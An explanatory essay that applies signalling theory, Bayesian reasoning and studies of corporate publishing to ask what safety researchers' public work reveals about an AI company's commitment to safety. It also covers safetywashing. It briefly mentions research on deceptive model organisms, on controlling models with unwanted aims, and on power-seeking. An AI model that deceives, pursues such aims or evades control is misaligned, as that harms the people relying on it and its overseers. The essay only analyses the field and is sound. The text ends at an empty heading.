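# What Safety Researchers' Public Work Reveals About an AI Company's Commitment to Safety

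## When does a visible act count as evidence of commitment?

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. California's law on such companies, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model that uses a large amount of computing power, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. Developing these models is expensive. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

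AI companies employ safety researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, study why a model might deceive its users or pursue aims nobody gave it, and build tools for monitoring models in use. Much of this work is private, but the researchers also participate publicly. They publish papers, post on forums, give talks and interviews, sign open letters, criticise their employers and occasionally resign in public. Outsiders can't sit in on company meetings, so this public participation is often the easiest thing for them to judge by, and a company whose researchers write a great deal about the dangers of AI tends to look as if it takes those dangers seriously.

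Whether it is one depends on what "takes seriously" means.

### Four things that observers run together

Talk about a company's attitude to safety usually mixes up four questions:

- what a researcher believes
- what the company permits its researchers to do and say
- what the company spends on safety
- what the company decides when safety conflicts with revenue or speed

Only the last question is about commitment, meaning a company's readiness to give up revenue, speed or control when safety requires it. The other three are about things that may cause commitment or result from it, but each of these can exist without it.

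Public work can show what a company's researchers believe without showing what the company will do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures, discussed the drawbacks of this one, and published Anthropic's own loss curve. There is no reason to doubt that both scientists mean what they wrote, and both are senior enough to influence what their companies do. But so far they have produced only two articles and two curves. Their companies would have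 to decide whether to respect a limit when a new model was about to cross it, the milestone was still some way off, and a competitor was ready to release.

Permission to publish reflects a company's rules, which can be loose on some matters and strict on others. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, and some would call it a safety reason, but readers still see only what Anthropic let METR publish, which is less than METR knows. The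 same gap exists when a company's own researchers publish, though readers usually aren't told about it.

Spending on safety is hard to interpret as evidence of commitment. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure covers only one week, and it is a share of research computing, not of all the company's computing power, so multiplying it by the $10 billion above would not give a safety budget. Anthropic itself cautioned that the share is a poor measure of total effort because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training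 a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate on the pace of development, which suggests that they reflect competition as well as the company's own priorities. Even a perfect figure would not show how a company decides what to release, since it could spend 20% on safety research and still release every model on schedule, or spend very little and hold a dangerous model back.

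*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns how the United States might reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, uses "commitment" in another sense, to mean a pledge to do or not do something in the future. Such a commitment is credible if adversaries believe it. A company's promise to delay a dangerous model is a commitment in this sense, but it is only evidence, and possibly weak evidence, of commitment in the sense of readiness.

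Readiness is hard to observe because it shows only when a conflict arises, and companies mostly settle such conflicts in private. It is also a matter of degree. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong (but still inadequate) safety culture, but he calls other decisions deeply disappointing. The arithmetic is simpler, though, if we pretend that every company is either committed or uncommitted and ask which kind an outsider is looking at.

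### Spence's condition

An employer choosing among applicants has a similar problem. The employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant wants to look productive. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when something the employer can see, such as education, gives information about an applicant's productivity.

In Spence's example, a worker in Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a worker in Group II is worth 2. Anyone can acquire education, but it doesn't make them more productive. Acquiring y units costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, counting effort and time as well as money. Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least y* units belongs to Group II, and so pays 2 to those who reach y* and 1 to everyone else. Education short of y* doesn't raise a worker's pay, so each worker chooses either 0 or y*.

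- A member of Group I stays at 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, that is, if y* is above 1.
- A member of Group II goes to y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, that is, if y* is below 2.

With any bar between 1 and 2, the two groups make different choices, and the employer finds after hiring that its belief was correct. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, both groups make the same choice, so the employer learns nothing from it.

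To carry this over to AI companies, let B be the value to a company of having outsiders believe that it is committed. The value might come from recruits, customers or friendlier regulators. An act separates the two kinds of company when

cost to a committed company < B < cost to an uncommitted company.

Take B = 10, in whatever units. All the numbers here are invented.

| Cost to committed | Cost to uncommitted | Net gain, committed | Net gain, uncommitted | Who does it |
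|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 4 | −4 | only the committed |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 8 | both |
| 12 | 20 | −2 | −10 | neither |

In the middle row, the act costs an uncommitted company twice as much, but this makes no difference because the doubled cost is still small and less than 10. The result also depends on B. If B rises to 15, the act in the top row becomes worthwhile for the uncommitted company too (it gains 1), so it stops separating the two kinds of company even though the act itself hasn't changed. A company may well value a reputation for safety more highly in the months before it seeks new investors or faces a new regulator, and a gesture made in those months deserves less weight than the same gesture made a year earlier.

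The same act can burden an uncommitted company more than a committed one. A binding promise to hold back a dangerous model takes little away from a committed company, which already intends to do so, but an uncommitted company gives up sales it meant to make. Scrutiny is also more damaging to a company with something to hide.

Once committed and uncommitted companies both do something, outsiders should stop rewarding it, but the practice can survive anyway. In a variant of Spence's example, the employer assumes that anyone below the bar, y*, belongs to Group I and treats anyone above it as an average worker. If the workers are split evenly between the groups and y* is below 0.5, everyone clears the bar to escape the lower wage. Spence calls the result "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Publishing some safety research could easily be such a prerequisite, which companies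 keep up because stopping would look bad.

A visible act may not be evidence of commitment if the law requires it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. Among the companies the law covers, having a framework therefore doesn't distinguish those committed to safety from the rest, though the framework's contents might.

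### Sacrifice is not the test

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with 196 students in Budapest that compared the intuitive idea that a signal is honest if it harms the sender with the game-theoretic one. In each of 20 rounds, a computer secretly assigned some players high quality and others low quality. Each of these players sent one of two symbols to a receiver, who then gave or refused them a prize of 1,200 forints. Both kinds of sender wanted the prize, but the receiver did well only by giving it to high-quality senders and refusing the others.

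The experimenters separately varied the price that high-quality senders paid for the stronger symbol and how much more it cost each kind of sender than the weaker one. In some treatments, high-quality senders received money for using the stronger symbol. When the extra cost was 1,500 forints for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones, with the prize of 1,200 between the two, 71% of the signals were honest. When both kinds faced the same extra cost, 56% were honest, and when neither faced any, 49% were, about what chance would produce. The price itself had no significant effect. Honesty was 59% when high-quality senders earned money from the signal, 57% when it was free to them and 60% when they paid.

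So a company that gives up a large sum for safety has not thereby shown much, if an uncommitted company would have found the same sacrifice worthwhile. And an act that costs a committed company nothing can be very good evidence if it would have cost the other kind a lot. Connelly, Certo and colleagues, in *Signaling Theory*, a review of management research, likewise describe the best signals as those that are highly costly for low-quality senders and less costly for high-quality ones. "Costly signal" should accordingly mean an act that is worth its price to a committed company and not to an uncommitted one. (Usage varies: CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to any statement or act whose sender pays a price for backing down, and distinguishes four kinds.)

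Even in the best condition, with feedback after every round, receivers in Budapest made the right decision only 58% of the time.

### Where AI companies differ from job applicants

Applying Spence's model outside the job market takes some care. Groups can be separated only if their signaling costs differ, but there must also be an act with a suitable cost. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would not tell the groups apart and three would cost Group II more than it gained. Safety may sometimes be like this. Any company can publish a blog post with almost no effort, while leaving the AI race altogether could put even a committed company out of business. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, raises the same difficulty, noting that AI developers can send easy signals without changing much of what they do, and that more demanding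 signals might be incompatible with competitive success.

A bigger difference is that outsiders get less feedback. The employer in the model eventually sees how productive each worker is and corrects any false belief about what education means, but an outsider rarely sees how an AI company resolves a conflict between safety and speed. Spence noted that beliefs about a level of education nobody chooses can persist indefinitely because no data contradict them. Beliefs about how a company would behave in a crisis it has never faced can persist for the same reason. Studies can easily use the language of signalling without checking beliefs against experience. A content analysis in *Signalling theory and equilibrium in strategic management research* found that most signalling studies in that field had not made full use of the separating equilibrium, in which experience confirms what the signal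 led people to expect.

Spence was writing about job applicants who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for accurate reporting, so they have to rely on costly signals instead. A few large AI companies, however, deal with the same regulators, recruits and journalists month after month, so a false statement can hurt them later if someone finds out.

The effort behind a visible act also changes over time. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared employers' and investors' impressions with what was already known about the writers' expertise. With ChatGPT the pitches became better and more alike, and screening accuracy fell by 4 to 9%. The evaluators also wanted more of the expensive evidence, such as background investigations. Accuracy rose, however, for writers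 from non-English-speaking countries, because in that group the tool helped experts more than non-experts. These experiments concern individuals' expertise, so they don't measure the effect for companies. But the mechanism should apply to a policy essay or a competent research paper, which anyone can now produce with less effort. Whether that makes papers worse evidence depends, again, on whose effort falls the most.

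### Cheap talk

Much public participation requires no real sacrifice. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it is about as easy to send if it is false as if it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a simple example of how such talk can still be useful.

A firm called Rayco wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding job if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability. In one version, she would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding one if it is low. She then has no reason to lie, so Rayco can learn her ability by asking her. In another version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

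When a company talks about its own commitment to safety, it is in Sally's second situation if it wants regulators and recruits to think it is committed whether or not it is. Rosenstock reaches a similar conclusion from studying AI companies, that explicit statements of ethical commitment cannot on their own signal ethical intent. Even a sincere announcement can be the same as one an insincere company would have made.

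The same company may be quite believable on technical matters. When its safety researchers explain how a monitoring method works, they and their readers outside the company usually both want the method to work, which is closer to Sally's first situation. A paper can therefore provide excellent evidence about a model but almost none about the company.

In intermediate cases, the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that talk can then be informative as long as it is imprecise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company's commitment may lie anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The company would like outsiders to guess 0.1 above the truth, but no higher, because a reputation for extreme caution would frighten investors. Outsiders can't take precise claims at face value, because if they believed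 a claim of 0.5, a company at 0.4 would make it. But suppose there are only two messages, a modest one from companies below 0.3 and a bold one from companies above it. Outsiders then guess the middle of each range, which is 0.15 for the modest message and 0.65 for the bold one. A company at exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Every company below 0.3 prefers the modest message and every company above it prefers the bold one, so none gains by lying.

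If the company wants outsiders to guess 0.25 too high instead of 0.1, the dividing line drops to 0 and every company sends the bold message. So the more a company stands to gain from looking better than it is, the coarser its believable statements become, until they carry no information. This might be part of why so many corporate statements on safety are vague, though there are other reasons, such as legal caution.

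Farrell and Rabin add that listeners can always ignore cheap talk completely and still be rational, but they don't think people should. They consider it more sensible to start from the literal meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### How far an act should move an observer

Real acts rarely separate the two kinds of company perfectly. Costs vary from company to company, managers misjudge what a reputation is worth, and some companies do the right thing for unrelated reasons. What an observer needs is a way to handle the cases in between, and Bayes' rule provides one. In its odds form it reads:

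odds after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the company is committed ÷ probability if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is infinite with perfect separation and 1 with perfect pooling, so perfect pooling leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in the following table are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The observer initially thinks the company is 50% likely to be committed.

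| Observation | If committed | If uncommitted | Likelihood ratio | Chance of commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company lets safety researchers publish | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Company does not let them publish | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Company does something rare and costly | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| Company does not do it | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% |

Publishing raises the observer's estimate that a company is committed only from 50% to 54%, because on these numbers nearly all committed companies publish and so do most of the others. The rare act raises the estimate to 91%, even though most committed companies never perform it. Its absence is therefore weak evidence against a company and lowers the estimate only to 42%.

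The second row is perhaps the surprising one. An outsider learns little from seeing an act that almost everybody performs, and much more from its absence. If these figures were even roughly right, a ban on publication would be more informative than a hundred published papers.

Two people who agree on an act's likelihood ratio can still disagree about the company if they started with different views of it. An observer who initially gives a company only a 10% chance of being committed should move to about 12% after seeing that it lets researchers publish, and to about 53% after seeing the rare act.

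Mostly, though, people will disagree about the ratio, especially its denominator, which is the probability that an uncommitted company would perform the act. If 15% of uncommitted companies would perform the rare act, rather than 3%, the ratio falls from 10 to 2 and the estimate from 91% to 67%. It is therefore more useful to ask how likely an uncommitted company would have been to do the same thing, given everything it stood to gain, than to ask how likely a committed company would have been, as a company's admirers tend to do. There is no good data on this, because the companies are few and nobody can look up afterwards which of them were committed, so any figure is a judgement. It is still better to state that judgement openly, so that others can dispute it, than to leave it implicit in the word "shows".

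What the absence of an act indicates depends on the rule the actor follows. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a game-theoretic paper about states in a crisis, gives an extreme example. Ordinarily, a signal has to be costly enough to discourage imitation. But if a state can bind itself beforehand to a rule about when it will send the signal, the smallest available cost is enough, and not sending the signal can then indicate greater resolve.

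METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers could treat the absence of such a notice as informative. Without such a rule, readers can't tell whether a passage has been removed. They have much the same problem interpreting silence from researchers whose contracts restrict what they may say.

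### Many signals with one cause

This section has so far covered one act at a time. In practice, an outsider sees dozens of papers, several interviews and a steady stream of posts, and together these seem to be stronger evidence of commitment than any one of them alone.

Weak signals can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Ten independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, have a combined ratio of about 5.6, which raises an even chance of commitment to 85%. But suppose the company made a single decision to let its safety researchers publish, and ten papers followed at the same rate as they would have in an uncommitted company with the same policy. Then the first paper is evidence of the policy, and the other nine add nothing about commitment. The probability stays at 54%, as it was after the first paper, and counting the papers separately would wrongly raise it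 to 85%.

For two observations, the correct calculation multiplies the likelihood ratio of the first by the likelihood ratio of the second *given the first*:

combined ratio = [P(first | committed) ÷ P(first | uncommitted)] × [P(second | first, committed) ÷ P(second | first, uncommitted)]

The last bracket is 1 if the second observation was bound to follow from the first in either kind of company. It is more than 1 if the second observation required a further choice that a committed company is more likely to make. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among companies that let researchers publish, 40% of the committed and 20% of the uncommitted also let them criticise a product launch in public. The bracket is then 2, and an observer who began with an even chance that the company is committed would, after seeing both, put it at about 70%. Allowing public criticism, a different kind of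 act from publishing, raises the estimate more than nine further papers do.

Visible acts can share causes other than a publication policy. A single communications budget can pay for a conference, a podcast and a series of essays. A single dispute can lead three people to resign in the same week, and those resignations are weaker evidence against the company than three over unrelated matters, years apart. CSET observes that sending more than one signal can have complementary or contradictory effects. An outsider who adds up the favorable signals should apply the same method to the unfavorable ones.

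A company can even act because another company did. Kaplan noted that labs rarely share data of the kind that Pachocki published, and described the release of Anthropic's loss curve as a response in kind. Once OpenAI had published its curve, Anthropic probably had less to lose by publishing its own, and refusing would have been more conspicuous, whether or not Anthropic was committed to safety. Anthropic's curve is useful for comparing the two companies' models, but it should count for less than OpenAI's as evidence of commitment.

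## Why do companies let their researchers publish at all?

A company's competitors can read the papers it publishes. *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* (2023), from the Spanish business school IESE, reports that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in May 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google's work by reading its papers and had used some of Google's discoveries to create ChatGPT. From then on, Google would prioritize keeping its findings in-house until its products were on the market.

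Yet most companies that do a lot of research publish some of it. *Do Firms Publish?* (Camerani, Rotolo and Grassano, 2018) examined 2,500 of the world's biggest corporate spenders on research and development, across 20 industries, and found that 84% had contributed to at least one scientific paper between 2011 and 2015. Very few of these companies could have published out of concern about AI. The likelihood ratio for publishing depends on how often an uncommitted company would publish, which depends on what it would lose and gain by publishing.

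### What rivals take

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examines what companies lose by publishing, using 800,000 papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015 and the patents that cited them. A company has probably used its own research if one of its patents cites the paper. If another company's patent cites it, the knowledge has leaked, which matters more the more closely the two companies compete.

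The 2020 working-paper version by Arora, Belenzon and Sheer covers 3,807 listed manufacturers. Companies published more when their own patents had cited their earlier papers, and less when rivals' patents had. For a company with average figures, one more citation from a rival's patents was associated with about 0.2 fewer papers a year, and one more from its own patents with about 0.3 more. Investors also valued a company's science more when the company used it and less when rivals did. The economists don't claim to have proved cause and effect, because a promising field could, for instance, produce both more papers and more citations. When they tried to correct for this using differences in tax credits for rivals' research, the estimated negative effect of rivals' citations grew.

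Apple, Microsoft and 3Com, for example, benefited from discoveries made at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto that Xerox failed to turn into products. But the laser printer allowed Xerox to recoup its investment, at least for a time.

All this suggests that an AI company should be wary of publishing a cheaper way to train models. It often has less to lose by publishing safety research. A method for detecting deception in a model wins a competitor few customers, and the company that invented it may even want competitors to use it, because an accident at one company could bring stricter rules for all of them. Publishing safety research while keeping training methods secret may therefore make a company look public-spirited, but a company that is not committed to safety has good reason to do the same.

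### What the company gets in return

*Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies of company publishing and sorts the motives they discuss into five groups. The review shows how often scholars discuss each motive, which may differ from how much it matters to managers. Many of the studies concern drug, biotechnology and chemical companies, so applying them to AI relies on analogy.

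Access to other people's knowledge is the motive that comes up most often, in 35% of the studies. Academic scientists share data and early results with people they expect to do the same, and may shut out those who don't. Papers can also prompt outsiders to work on a company's problems at their own expense. Camerani and colleagues cite an earlier study of British biotechnology companies developing therapies, which found that writing papers with academics helped bring more new drugs into development. Even an AI company indifferent to safety would want academics to examine its models for flaws, and would publish enough to interest them.

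Almost as many studies discuss recruitment. Researchers want a reputation that they can take to their next job, so some accept a lower salary in return for permission to publish. Publications also give managers an easy way to measure performance. One of the studies found that laboratory staff at biopharmaceutical companies who published more received larger year-end bonuses. Even a company that wasn't committed to safety would let its researchers publish on safety if it needed talented people who cared about it.

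A company may also publish an invention to make it harder for rivals to patent the idea and charge the company for using it. In 1994 Merck released data on human gene sequences, which stopped others from taking ownership of genes it needed for developing heart and cholesterol drugs. A company that is losing a patent race may publish to raise the standard that the leader's invention has to meet. Rotolo and colleagues note that this motive has the least empirical research behind it, and it may explain very little of what AI companies publish on safety. Still, a company that is not committed to safety might publish a safety technique just so it can keep using it for free, and the paper would look the same as one meant to help everybody.

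A fourth motive is reputation. When a good journal accepts a paper, people outside the company have checked it, which makes it more believable than a press release. Much AI safety research, though, comes out on company websites or as preprints, without this check. One study in the review found that publishing raised companies' market value. But the reputation a company gains is mostly for competence. It might do excellent research on deception in AI models and still release a model that deceives people. A company that wasn't committed to safety would also publish and publicize its most impressive safety work.

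Papers also help sell products. Doctors tend to trust an article in a leading journal more than a company's marketing, and drug regulators want evidence. In a sample of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 1999 and 2004, each had about 19 publications on average. The closest equivalent in AI is a report showing that a new model is hard to misuse. Committed and uncommitted companies ought to differ here, because an uncommitted one would publish the tests its model passed and leave out the failures. But a reader who doesn't know which tests the company ran can't tell what is missing.

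### Papers for investors

Companies may not act on these motives much, but *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure* (Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that they adjust their publishing to suit one audience, investors.

Companies that attract more attention from financial analysts also publish more, but analysts may simply prefer companies that are open about their research, so comparing companies would not settle the matter. Baruffaldi and colleagues instead looked at what happened when brokerage houses merged or closed. Some analysts then stopped following certain companies, for reasons unrelated to those companies, and investors were left knowing less about them. Between 2000 and 2010, 43 such mergers and closures affected 760 American companies that did research. On average, these companies had about 16 analysts each and lost one.

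Over the next three years, the companies published 10.5 to 12.6% more papers than they would have if they had followed the trend at unaffected companies. Most of the rise came between the year before the loss and the year after it. Their research spending and number of patents didn't change, and their hiring of scientists didn't change meaningfully. The companies most likely did the same amount of research as before but published more of it.

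Publications rose by up to 23.5% among companies short of money, but there was no clear effect among those with enough. They also rose by up to 23% where rivals had little to learn from a company's disclosures, and hardly at all where rivals had a lot to learn. Baruffaldi and colleagues quote a 2008 conference call in which an investor, unhappy about the share price, asked the head of Aastrom Biosciences why the company was so quiet about its work, and was told that only clinical data solid enough to survive peer review would attract the investors the company wanted.

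The study covers all kinds of science at listed companies more than fifteen years ago, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages at AI companies. But the conditions that produced the largest effects fit AI safety research fairly well. Frontier AI companies need huge amounts of outside money, and their safety papers usually give rivals less to copy than papers on training methods would. If a company publishes a burst of safety papers shortly before it raises money, it may only be releasing more of the research it had already done.

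### Which safety research pays for itself

Some safety research makes a company's products better, and some could cause the company trouble. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by type and considered whether each type would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its models more useful. They left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff, partly because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. Their analysis therefore describes, in effect, what a company would research if it didn't care about safety for its own sake.

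The following table condenses the main judgements of Delaney and colleagues. They are reasoned guesses, not measurements.

| Type of research | What the company may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: training models on people's judgements of their answers | Much more helpful products, fewer offensive answers | Little |
| Honesty: getting models to report what they "believe" | More reliable products, new markets | Little |
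| Robustness: keeping models dependable on unusual or hostile inputs | Customers with high-stakes uses, fewer embarrassments | Some peak performance |
| Safety evaluations: testing models for dangerous properties | Evidence for regulators and customers, influence over the tests | Reputation, if a model fails |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a model reasons internally | Technical recruits, insights that may improve later models | Freedom from rules that such research would make possible |
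| Control: keeping a model harmless even if it has aims its developer doesn't want | Wider use of models, standing among experts | Good publicity, since the work assumes that the company's models may have bad intentions |
| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing a model's tendency to acquire power | Little in the short term | Some of the abilities that make AI agents valuable |
| Model organisms: deliberately building models that misbehave, in order to study them | Little | Public calm, light regulation, protection from lawsuits |

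Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of safety research that earns back its cost. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, so even a company with no interest in safety has good reason to work on it.

By contrast, Delaney and colleagues expected research on model organisms to remain unattractive to AI companies. An experiment that produces a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. It may also create legal risk, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew how its products could be unsafe. Delaney and colleagues added that researchers at Anthropic had pioneered this work and that Anthropic might continue it even if doing so went against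 the incentives of AI companies in general.

Suppose that research on human feedback is as weak a signal as publishing in general was in the earlier example, and raises an observer's confidence that a company is committed only from 50% to 54%. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that 60% of committed companies and 20% of uncommitted ones would publish research on model organisms. The likelihood ratio for that research is 3, so it should raise the same observer's confidence from 50% to 75%. Published work with little product value is therefore stronger evidence of commitment than work that also improves the product.

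This claim concerns what the research reveals, not how much good it does. A better way of training models on human feedback might prevent more harm than any number of papers on model organisms and still reveal almost nothing about the company.

Research that makes no money doesn't prove a company's commitment either. A handful of researchers cost a frontier AI company very little, and it might keep them on for the sake of its image. In Spence's terms, employing them is too cheap to separate committed companies from uncommitted ones. Research on model organisms may be a better signal because it could lead to strict regulation, which would be expensive, especially for an uncommitted company. Such a company would have to change its plans, whereas a committed one would already be doing some of what the rules required.

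The commercial value of a topic also changes. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues saw little product value in research on control, except that it might let companies use models in more settings. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and customers presumably want to know that somebody can monitor and stop the agents. So a paper on control is probably weaker evidence of commitment to safety today than it was then.

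Gaps in what a company publishes also need careful interpretation. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may withhold robustness research because it would help attackers, so a company with few papers on the subject may still be doing plenty of work on it.

### Safetywashing

Critics call it safetywashing when a company displays safety work that makes the company or its products look safer than they are. The word imitates "greenwashing", which originally described hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. Reusing towels does save water, but a hotel had reason to ask anyway, and guests might conclude that it would also protect the environment at its own expense.

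An AI company could do something similar by choosing whatever kind of safety research suits it, or by calling it "safety" when it makes a chatbot inoffensive. It could also promote its safety team in the press while giving it little power. Critics worry that if outsiders give the company credit for these things, it has less reason to do anything harder, and that people who want to reduce the danger may end up working for a company that adds to it.

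People who use the term "safetywashing" disagree about whether it has to be deliberate. Some define it as misleading people, which at least suggests intent. Others apply it to any research that a company's incentives have skewed, for example when the researchers' mistakes repeatedly suit their employer. On this view, the researchers may be sincere, because people are good at deceiving themselves and a large organisation can come to favour convenient conclusions without anyone deciding that it should.

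The main objection to this broader use is practical. Well-meaning researchers hear an accusation of bad faith and stop listening, so some people would prefer a word that makes clear the problem is usually accidental. Defenders of the broader use answer that good intentions don't remove responsibility. If someone's safety research makes a tobacco company look more responsible than it is, they argue, that person is accountable for the effect even after sincerely concluding that the work is fine.

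An outsider who only wants to judge the company can ignore most of this argument, because an uncommitted company might well produce the same papers by employing sincere researchers. Intent matters more for predicting what happens next. A company that misleads people on purpose will look for another way to appear committed once observers stop believing the first, while researchers who have merely drifted towards convenient topics may choose different ones when somebody points this out.

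A researcher at an AI company has argued that goodwill alone is a poor explanation for why companies fund research on extreme risks, such as humanity losing control of AI. Most people find the subject strange, and a company could buy much more goodwill for the same money with other kinds of safety work or with projects to spread the benefits of AI. In the researcher's view, suspicion should therefore fall mainly on those more popular causes.

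On this view, research on extreme risks costs a company more than the resulting reputation is worth, so an uncommitted company wouldn't do it. That seems right for reputation among the general public and most customers. Delaney and colleagues cite surveys in which majorities worry about AI and support safety efforts, but they too expect research on control and model organisms to have little publicity value. However, a good reputation with some smaller audiences may be worth a great deal to a company.

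Safety-minded funders are one such audience. Less expensive gestures are unlikely to impress people who think AI could cause a catastrophe, so a young company hoping for their money might find research on extreme risks well worth the expense. This applies less to a large frontier company, which has to raise most of its money from people who mainly want a return.

Whether publishing helps a company with regulators depends on the research. Governments increasingly want companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer to develop such tests themselves to shape them. That could be harmless, since companies know technical details that outsiders don't, but it could also produce tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. An uncommitted company can therefore benefit greatly from publishing evaluations of extreme risks. It has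 little to gain from publishing research on model organisms, because that research gives regulators evidence for rules the company would rather avoid.

The researcher's argument is weakest when the audience is potential recruits. Many of the people who worry most about extreme risks are good at machine learning and can tell a serious research programme from a token one. A strong interpretability team will do more to attract someone who wants to study how models reason than a promise to share the benefits of AI. Delaney and colleagues likewise expect impressive interpretability work to help with hiring, even though most customers will never notice it. Some of the people it attracts will go on to improve the company's products, so even a company that thought extreme risks were nonsense might find a research group on them worth funding.

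## Is public visibility mainly a way to recruit and keep researchers?

Recruitment is probably the commercial motive for publishing that applies most directly to safety researchers, because many of them could work elsewhere in AI and have strong views about what their work is for. Letting them publish may be cheaper than giving them a raise. Economists have measured how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, though mainly among biologists, and for papers rather than posts or interviews.

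### What publishing cost a biologist

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, starts from two reasons why a firm might let its scientists publish. Scientists may like taking part in open science, in which case the firm can pay them less. Or publishing may make them more productive, because scientists who publish learn of other people's discoveries sooner, and they may then bargain for a share of the gain. In slightly simplified notation, Stern's equation is

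pay = bA + (sg − t)AP

where A is the scientist's ability, b is what a firm pays for each unit of ability, and P is 1 if the firm allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't. The gain in productivity is g, the scientist's share of that gain is s, and t is the strength of the taste for publishing. If t is bigger than sg, scientists pay to publish. Ability multiplies the second term because the best scientists win most of the recognition and make the best use of outside contacts.

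The pay that researchers give up in order to publish is hard to measure. Firms that expect to hire able scientists gain the most from allowing publication, so the firms that allow it tend to employ people who would be well paid anywhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ann could earn $100,000 at a firm that forbids publishing or $75,000 at one that allows it. Ben, who is less able, could earn $75,000 or about $56,000. Each would give up a quarter of their pay to publish. But if Ann takes the job with publishing and Ben takes the one without, both earn $75,000, and comparing their salaries would wrongly suggest that Ann gave up nothing.

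Stern avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person, since Ann's ability is the same for every offer she receives. Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates, mostly in temporary postdoctoral posts, who were finishing a search for a permanent job. Of the 107 who took part, 66 had at least two research offers, for a total of 166 offers.

Across all the offers, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When Stern compared only offers to the same person, those jobs paid 27% less, though the paper's headline figure is 25%. The result held after Stern allowed for bonuses, stock options, promotion prospects and type of employer. Among non-academic jobs alone, the pay gap was somewhat smaller and only marginally significant.

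More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, and the salary analysis covered only 123 offers, so the estimate probably depends on about a dozen jobs that forbade it. Those jobs may also have been unattractive in ways the survey didn't measure, and paid more for that reason. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

Stern estimates that non-academic employers that strongly rewarded publishing paid about 20% less than those that didn't reward it at all. If salaries make up two-thirds of a research budget, a firm paying 20% less can employ about 15% more scientists of the same quality for the same money, so even a smaller discount would be worth having.

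### What other scientists would accept

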